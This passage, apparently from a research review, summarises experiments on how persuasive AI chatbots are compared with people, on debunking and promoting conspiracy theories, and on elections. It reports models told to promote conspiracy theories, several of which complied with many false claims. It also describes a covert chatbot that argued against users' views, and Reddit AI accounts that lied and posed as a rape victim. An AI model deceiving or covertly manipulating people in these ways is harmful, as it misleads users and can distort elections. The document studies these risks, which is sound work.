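| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

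The debaters and tournament winners earned a larger bonus for each conversation the better they performed relative to the AI. Skill clearly mattered, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary people. But the AI's effect was about 13 points, and its lead over the best human group was larger than that group's lead over the worst.

Averages might hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately. The most persuasive, a debater who had been coached, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

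The format of the contest suited the AI. Everyone had to type, and the humans could not paste in prepared text or start writing until their partner had replied. They also lacked the face and voice of a doorstep canvasser and the years of trust that a friend or family doctor can draw on. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows, or to speech. On speech, they note that earlier research found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages.

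### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

Chess players got better by studying the programs that beat them, and debaters might do the same. The researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same round of testing, their deficit went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The table shows a smaller deficit before coaching because it uses the AI's average over all three experiments.)

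Limiting the AI's speed and reply length made much more difference. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and began answering in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers had some of the models write replies of roughly the debaters' length and wait about as long to send them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. Conversations ran to as many turns as before, so the AI did not lose its lead simply because people lost interest sooner.

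This suggests that the AI is more persuasive than humans because it can deliver so much material, and the researchers think the number of claims is what matters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It predicted which human groups were more persuasive, and also which AI models were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between the unrestricted AI and the humans.

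People's ratings of their partners also fit this account. They scored the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it had understood them.

The number of claims does not fully explain these results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they were still making fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. So the debaters were more persuasive per claim, either because they chose better claims or because they did something that a count of claims does not measure. The restriction also changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so it is impossible to tell from the restriction alone which of the three made the AI so persuasive.

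### Who notices the errors?

Participants mostly could not spot false claims, so they lacked one protection against a partner who made many of them. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

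Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. People can't reliably tell which kind of model they talked to from how well informed they feel afterwards. The accuracy of AI persuasion therefore depends mostly on the companies that train the models and the operators who write their instructions.

### Donations, and what was left months later

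The last experiment in the series measured donations rather than opinions. Canvassers from the same firm competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave larger amounts.

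The model was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, information-dense conversations were less effective than others at getting people to act, so the kind of information may matter more than the amount when the aim is action. The AI had the advantage of a strategy that earlier experiments had already identified. People were also giving away only a small sum they had just received, and the results might differ for a monthly direct debit.

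In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Of those who had discussed policy proposals, 2,782 rated them once more, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the researchers detected no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

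A shift of 1.9 points is small but informative, because people who had clicked carelessly or told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have no reason to give a different answer most of a year later. By then, the AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the newer models' effects faded at a similar rate at first, most of what survived the first month had gone by the tenth. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter more than the same conversation a year earlier. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations, which are closer to how people use chatbots, sustain the effect.

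### Why did earlier comparisons find no gap?

Chatbots have become more persuasive partly because the underlying models have improved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, in an experiment with 5,267 people and three issues. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos. Chen, Kalla and Le, who also worked on that study, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models in nearly the same setting, and the chatbots were more persuasive than the videos. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for cheaper in-state college tuition, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the video figure came from the earlier study because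 of a technical fault.

These percentages measure how many people end up on the chatbot's side, so they cannot be compared directly with points on a 0-100 scale. A seven-turn conversation also takes much more of a person's time than a one-minute video, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a campaign should spend its money. The older chatbot had the same extra time, however, so time cannot explain why the newer ones did better.

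Models of the same generation differ as well. In a second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had four of them argue against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, all after subtracting the change in a control group. The models ranked in the same order on both issues. A study that tests one model can therefore understate or overstate how persuasive AI in general could be at the time.

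The format of a study probably matters just as much. If a human and a model each write one message of similar length, and the human has as much time as they need, the model gains no advantage from its speed. The slowed-down AI only matched the coached debaters under conditions close to these. Pooling such studies would give an average difference near zero even if the same models would be more persuasive than humans in live conversation. The meta-analysis notes that its average does not rule out real differences between settings, so it and the newer experiments can both be right.

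### Why would more claims persuade?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists three ways that giving more reasons could make a chatbot more persuasive, but says its data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose a chatbot gives the homeowner thirty reasons to buy a heat pump, where her neighbour gave her three. Each reason might move her a little further. Or she might be won over by the one reason that matters to her, such as that the pump also cools the house in summer. Or she might weigh none of them and conclude that a case with so many points in its favour must be strong.

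Some of the figures nevertheless count against the idea that each claim adds the same amount. At the 0.3 points per claim found in 2025, the gap of more than 30 claims between the AI and the debaters should have produced a difference of about 10 points, but the actual difference was 6. The comparison is rough, because the models and issues were different, but it suggests that later claims add less than early ones. The other two explanations both predict this. Under one, further reasons have no effect on the homeowner once she has heard about summer cooling. Under the other, a case with 37 claims hardly looks stronger than one with 30.

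The finding that false claims work as well as true ones rules out the possibility that people were checking the claims and setting aside the bad ones. It is consistent with the idea that people just count claims, but it fits the other explanations equally well, since a false claim that sounds plausible can add to the overall case or be the one that persuades someone.

A different explanation is that the AI gives people too little chance to argue back. By the time the homeowner has thought of an objection to the first point, the AI has made five more. Psychologists generally find that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny fade sooner, so if this explanation were right, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans'. But after 5 to 10 months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is evidence against the explanation, though not strong evidence,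 because both remaining effects were so small.

People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, as they did in Tomaino's experiments. Tormala describes similar results in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. People were more open to the opposing side's case when it came from an AI, which they considered better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. If this advantage depends on AI seeming neutral, AI could lose it by seeming biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive in three-round conversations correcting misconceptions about economics when people had reason to think it politically biased. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

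However, the belief that the partner is an AI cannot fully explain why these conversations persuade. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that they work even when people think the AI is human. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, nobody told participants what they were talking to, although many must have guessed when a 294-word reply arrived in under a second. Slowing the AI down made it seem more human and also less persuasive, which would fit Tomaino's finding and the theory about claims equally well.

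The findings from Chen and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with that theory. They used the instruction to supply facts that had worked best in 2025, and on average it gave no advantage over telling the model to persuade. In the November experiment, it appeared to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20.3% against 17.4%) and Grok 4 (13.7% against 10.4%), but it cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half, from 20.4% to 11.0%. They then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers was not associated with the size of the shift. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, was associated with larger shifts, and rebutting them was associated with smaller ones.

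The ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment, because a chatbot may urge action when someone already seems convinced and argue when they resist. A rating for sources and numbers also isn't the same as a count of claims. But in the experiment, the researchers assigned the instructions at random, so GPT-5's drop is hard to dismiss. One possibility is that the instruction made GPT-5 replace something that worked, such as its frequent calls to action, with statistics that added little to what it was already saying.

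In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, calls it an open question why facts should help chatbots in particular. The contest with human persuaders gives part of an answer, because people who made more claims were also more persuasive but could not make very many in the time. None of these experiments varied the number of claims at random while keeping the length and speed of the messages the same, which would be needed to settle whether the claims themselves persuade people.

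## Does AI persuade people of truths more easily than of falsehoods?

If chatbots persuade mainly by giving people reasons and evidence, they may persuade people of truths more easily than of falsehoods, because the true side of a question usually has more good evidence behind it. The finding that inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones doesn't settle this, because it concerns individual claims, not the conclusions they support. A model can use false details to argue for a true conclusion, or true details to argue for a false one.

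### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the hope comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Influential theories hold that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too weak and too general. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to answer those reasons. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

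Popular Science's *How an AI 'debunkbot' can change a conspiracy theorist's mind* (2024) reports that talking to a chatbot lowered participants' confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed by 16.8 points on average, or about a fifth. The effect was still there two months later. Around a quarter of participants gave up the theory, but most still believed it afterwards. Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, argues in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs behind such beliefs remain. When people named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MKUltra mind-control experiments, the model confirmed it.

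In 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that the study's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the drop still lasted two months. Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

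People might have changed their minds because of the evidence, because they took the AI for a neutral authority, or because it was patient with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations with 2,193 Americans by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others that the exchange was a debate. In other conditions they told the model to inform rather than persuade, roughly halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect, but telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments did. The groups were large enough to give a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but a smaller reduction could have been missed.

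The result for shorter replies is surprising, given the evidence that chatbots persuade more when they make more claims. The model may have kept the points that answered the person's own reasons and dropped the rest.

### When little is known yet

A week after a shocking event, a chatbot has hardly any evidence to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about one of the attacks. Half discussed their view with a Google Gemini model that argued against it. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced pieces of information, and the rest debated the model on whether cats or dogs make better companions.

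Compared with the chat about pets, the conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points after the attack on Trump and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death. The fact sheet lowered it by little more than 1 point. But the fact sheet was the same for everyone, so it may have done worse because it wasn't tailored to the reader, and not because it wasn't a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single message worked well when it addressed the reader's own beliefs.

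The model argued differently when it was short of facts. Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the man who shot Trump, and the model relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. This is still an appeal to reason, since a lack of evidence for a plot is a good reason to be less sure of one. These conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. After Kirk's death, when more was known, the conversations raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with the control group.

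Some evidence suggests that the scepticism carried over to later events. After police found a second gunman near Trump two months later, participants who had discussed the first attack with the model had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people, compared with the other participants. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The Kirk result deserves more weight because the researchers had preregistered that test and had 872 returning participants, compared with 270 in the earlier one.

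The method also has a weakness when events are recent. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered. Instructing a model to argue against a conspiracy theory assumes that the theory is false, when investigators may not yet know whether it is. Neither experiment had the model argue for a conspiracy theory, so they cannot show whether the truth was more persuasive.

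### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The researchers chose unsure people because believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The results are simple before-to-after changes, with no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

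In the first two experiments, the researchers let the model make up evidence. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, so arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage on average. The safeguards also made little difference, since the standard version argued for conspiracy theories about as readily as the version without them.

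Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to more or less abandon it. The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap between 16% and 7%. Participants started at 55 on average, and anyone who starts at 40 or higher can fall 40 points, but only those who start at 60 or lower can rise that far. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the fourth experiment, with newer models, also found more large changes from arguing against the theory.

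People's impressions of the model were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, and they did not see it as more biased. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people rated it more favourably when it argued against the theory. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the model argued for or against the theory.

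The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and the model rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But this correction came within minutes, with an admission of deception, from a model with access to the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get such a correction.

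### What people would share

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Even with the two models that most increased willingness to share supporting posts, the rise was under 9 points and not quite statistically significant.

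This gap appeared even among people whose own belief had not moved towards the model's position. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, partly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the advantage may depend on whether a claim is respectable rather than whether it is true. Someone who comes to believe in a real cover-up might also keep quiet about it if her friends consider the idea absurd. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to cause anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

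### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same question on topics with definite answers. In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions, ranging from trivia to forecasts. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The persuaders tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and towards the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion.

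| Persuader | Correct answers when steering towards the right option | Correct answers when steering towards the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when persuading people of truths and lowered it by 15.1 when persuading them of falsehoods, while human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in either direction. Falsehoods seem slightly more persuasive, but Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy could fall further than it could rise. When people get 70% right on their own, accuracy can rise by at most 30 points but fall by up to 70.

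A simple model helps make the comparison fair. Suppose that out of 100 questions, people know the answers to 40 and guess the other 60, getting half of those right, for a score of 70. A persuader who can change only guesses then has 30 wrong ones to correct and 30 right ones to spoil. Claude corrected about 12 of the wrong guesses and spoiled about 15 of the right ones, so it was no better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods where they were guessing. The model is only a rough guide, because real quiz-takers are sometimes confident of a wrong answer.

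People were protected mostly by what they already knew, which also helped them judge the AI. Over the ten questions, their willingness to follow Claude towards wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline for right answers. People who stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its suggestions less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found similar patterns.

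Repeated contact can therefore give the truth an advantage, provided that people know enough to catch the AI making a mistake. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people got no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong remained as persuasive as one that was always right. Claude still persuaded people to some extent after they caught it making a mistake, though these results come from exploratory analyses of a short quiz.

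### An advantage that depends on the model

Truth had the clearest advantage when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in their third experiment, told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. These arguments raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

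About half of this advantage arose because the model didn't always follow its instructions. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have complied whether told to argue for or against the theory, the gap between the two effects shrank from 6.4 points to 3.1, which was barely statistically significant.

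A model can also mislead people without making false claims. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The model picked out suggestive facts and left out the context, as the heat pump manufacturer's chatbot does when it never mentions running costs. Requiring every claim to be true therefore weakens the case a model can make for a false conclusion, but does not prevent it from arguing for that conclusion.

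The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time. The researchers again allowed them to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the models' own safeguards.

| Model, when told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
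| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 was instructed to increase belief in the theory, but it argued against the theory in most of its conversations and refused in others, so belief fell. The other three models mostly followed the instruction. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and still had the largest effect, which is further evidence that a persuader does not need to lie much.

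People have some tendencies that favour the truth. They more often abandon a false theory altogether than become convinced of one, they are reluctant to spread conspiracy theories, and they grow warier of a chatbot after catching it in an error. But in a single conversation about something they are unsure of, AI seems to move them towards a falsehood about as easily as towards the truth. Any advantage for the truth in such a conversation depends mainly on what developers train the model to refuse and what operators tell it to do.

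A stronger form of the hopeful hypothesis is that when people hear both sides, the better case wins. These experiments did not test it fairly, because participants heard one persuader at a time. The corrections came closest to a fair test, and the truth won easily there, but only after the researchers had told people that the first AI had probably misled them.

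## Does AI persuasion work in elections and everyday use?

In almost all the experiments so far, people heard the AI's case because researchers paid them to talk with it. Outside experiments, few people ask a chatbot to change their mind about an issue like taxes. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of an AI that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity came up during ordinary use.

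Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group got a chatbot built to argue covertly against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second got an unmodified chatbot. The third got the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

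The effect of the open conversation shows that people were willing to reconsider this policy. The covert chatbot's small effect is harder to explain, because it is an average over all its users, including any who never mentioned the policy. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, a shift of 0.34 standard deviations among those users would produce the same average, and covert argument would work about as well as open argument on the people it reached. But if the policy came up for everyone, covert argument hardly works at all. For a country's elections, the average effect matters more than the reason for it. However, a developer who wanted more influence could have the chatbot raise the policy itself. The study did not test this.

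The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The experiment covered one policy, on which people already had a view, so the result may not hold for a local candidate they have never heard of. The estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow this, but the estimate would still be hard to tell apart from zero, or from an effect twice as large.

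### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that a voter has to receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies this account to AI and criticises earlier research for measuring almost only acceptance.

Suppose 5% of voters have a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, it moves each of them by 10 points on a 0-100 scale, and 15% of the effect lasts until they vote. The average lasting shift across the electorate is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.15 = 0.075 points. The 10 points and the 15% are close to what the survey experiments found, if the conversation happens several months before the vote. The 5% is an assumption.

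Doubling a model's persuasiveness would raise the average to 0.15 points, while getting every voter into a conversation would raise it to 1.5, so reach has far more room to grow. Rand, who worked on the 2024 election experiment, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that a conversation had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. A campaign could make up that difference by showing an ad to four times as many people, which is usually much easier than getting people to chat with a model.

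*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates from simulations that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The estimates build on the paper's finding that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive once people were paying attention. In its first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points.

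At that rate, a campaign needs nearly eight conversations to gain one supporter, so $48 to $74 per supporter works out to about $6 to $10 per conversation. Newer models are more persuasive, so the cost per supporter has probably fallen if reaching people costs the same as before. But the researchers warned that campaigns could scale up their usual methods much more easily than chatbot conversations. At these prices, a campaign spending $10 million on conversations would need more than a million people willing to talk to its chatbot.

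### The 2026 midterms

Some campaigns tried to start conversations through AI-powered text messages before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and got over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In West Virginia, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives, sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%. If each of those conversations had produced a 10-point shift, the average shift among everyone the campaign texted would have been 0.17 points, before any of the effect faded.

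Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says that 10% to 20% of the people who do reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than the conversations in the experiments. His firm trained its agents in deep canvassing, although Hackenburg and colleagues had found that method less effective in short conversations than a plain instruction to persuade.

None of these figures measures how many people changed their minds. Convos.ai, another company in this business, has its system score each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The score helps the campaign decide whom to contact again, but without a control group it cannot show whether the conversation changed anyone's view.

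Campaigns increased their spending on AI-generated advertisements from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost (NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026)). One ad, from the Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers in Michigan, showed his opponent Abdul El-Sayed plotting inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks such ads often failed because they were absurd.

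These ads are a poor test of the abilities the experiments measured, because the AI only made the pictures for a fixed video. Using AI this way makes an ad cheaper to produce but not necessarily more persuasive.

Foreign governments had trouble finding an audience. According to CNA, US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, with apparently minimal results. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots, and produced more than 150,000 posts, but it targeted Israeli and French elections as well as American ones. An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles under invented names, mostly about US-Iran relations rather than the midterms.

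*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for evidence in election results that AI ads changed votes. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, since they bought most of them. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. The polls were wrong by four points for reasons other than AI ads, and an error that size would hide an AI effect of half a point in either direction. The polls would also have picked up any persuasion that happened before they were taken, so comparing them with the results would miss it. A candidate's defeat doesn't show that his ads did nothing, because he might have lost by more without them. Measuring the effect on votes would have required a randomised experiment.

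### What people think of AI outreach

A campaign may also lose goodwill by using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The study randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human or a chatbot.

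In both countries, people rated contact by a chatbot as less acceptable, less beneficial and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions than contact by a human. They also expected to avoid such campaigns more in future and thought worse of the organisation responsible. Openly trying to persuade people worsened the same five ratings, whether a chatbot or a human was talking to them. The researchers did not find the same negative effect of using AI on the sixth outcome, willingness to take part.

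So people may disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and talk to it anyway, and knowing that it is an AI does not seem to make them harder to persuade. In the tuition experiment from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. The penalty probably falls on the campaign's reputation instead, though people in the newer study were judging a description and had not received the texts themselves. Parsi seems to have taken the risk seriously, since he says he phoned every voter who raised concerns about his chatbot.

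### How much do small effects matter?

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing a view they already hold. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and treat the AI as a trusted source. The campaign response rates support both on the difficulty of getting attention, and Kalla's experiment suggests that using a chatbot people already use does not automatically solve that problem.

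But people increasingly bring political questions to chatbots themselves. Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the wording of the survey question, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Its researchers also found that ChatGPT's personalised answers slanted slightly towards the user's own party, which seems more likely to reinforce a vote than to change it.

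Trust matters most when voters know little and ask for a recommendation. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values, and narrowed the choice to two Democrats. He finished the whole ballot in half an hour. Siebelink wanted help forming an opinion, whereas Kalla's covert chatbot had to change opinions people already held. A chatbot with a hidden preference might have influenced him much more. Lin and colleagues' large effects on a little-known ballot measure suggest this, but Kalla's experiment did not cover that case.

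Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that helps people stand for office, built a system that tracks what chatbots tell voters about its candidates. Marketplace reports that the group found chatbots did not recognise a Denver-area transit board race. One candidate responded by getting profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents. This made voters better informed, but a less scrupulous candidate could use the same method to plant flattering claims. Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind the system, says candidates have an "immense amount of control" over the answers, though he has an interest in saying so.

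Small effects could also decide a close race. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, about one in 25 people in the US, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, switched their voting intention, according to Rand in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If a campaign in a district of 100,000 voters got 5,000 of its rival's supporters to talk to its chatbot just before polling day, 200 would switch at the US rate. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 400 votes.

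That would be enough to overturn a few very close results. But at Vector's response rate, the campaign would need to send about 430,000 texts, more than four for every voter in the district, to get 5,000 conversations. Its rival could text people too, which would cancel some of the gain. Rand himself points out that people may not vote the way they say they intend to.

The company that runs a popular chatbot could reach voters without sending any texts. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the shift from Kalla's covert chatbot is about 0.85 points. If a third of voters used such a chatbot, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.28 points, nearly four times the 0.075 in the earlier sum. The effect would not have to last for months, because the chatbot could keep arguing until polling day. The true effect may be zero, and the estimate comes from one policy, but the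 calculation shows how a widely used chatbot could do harm even if its effect on each user is tiny.

Influence of that kind might also go unnoticed. Investigators can describe only the operations they catch, and Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that others may come to light only much later. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert attempt at AI persuasion that seems to have worked. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of real users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so part of their success came from manipulation rather than persuasion.

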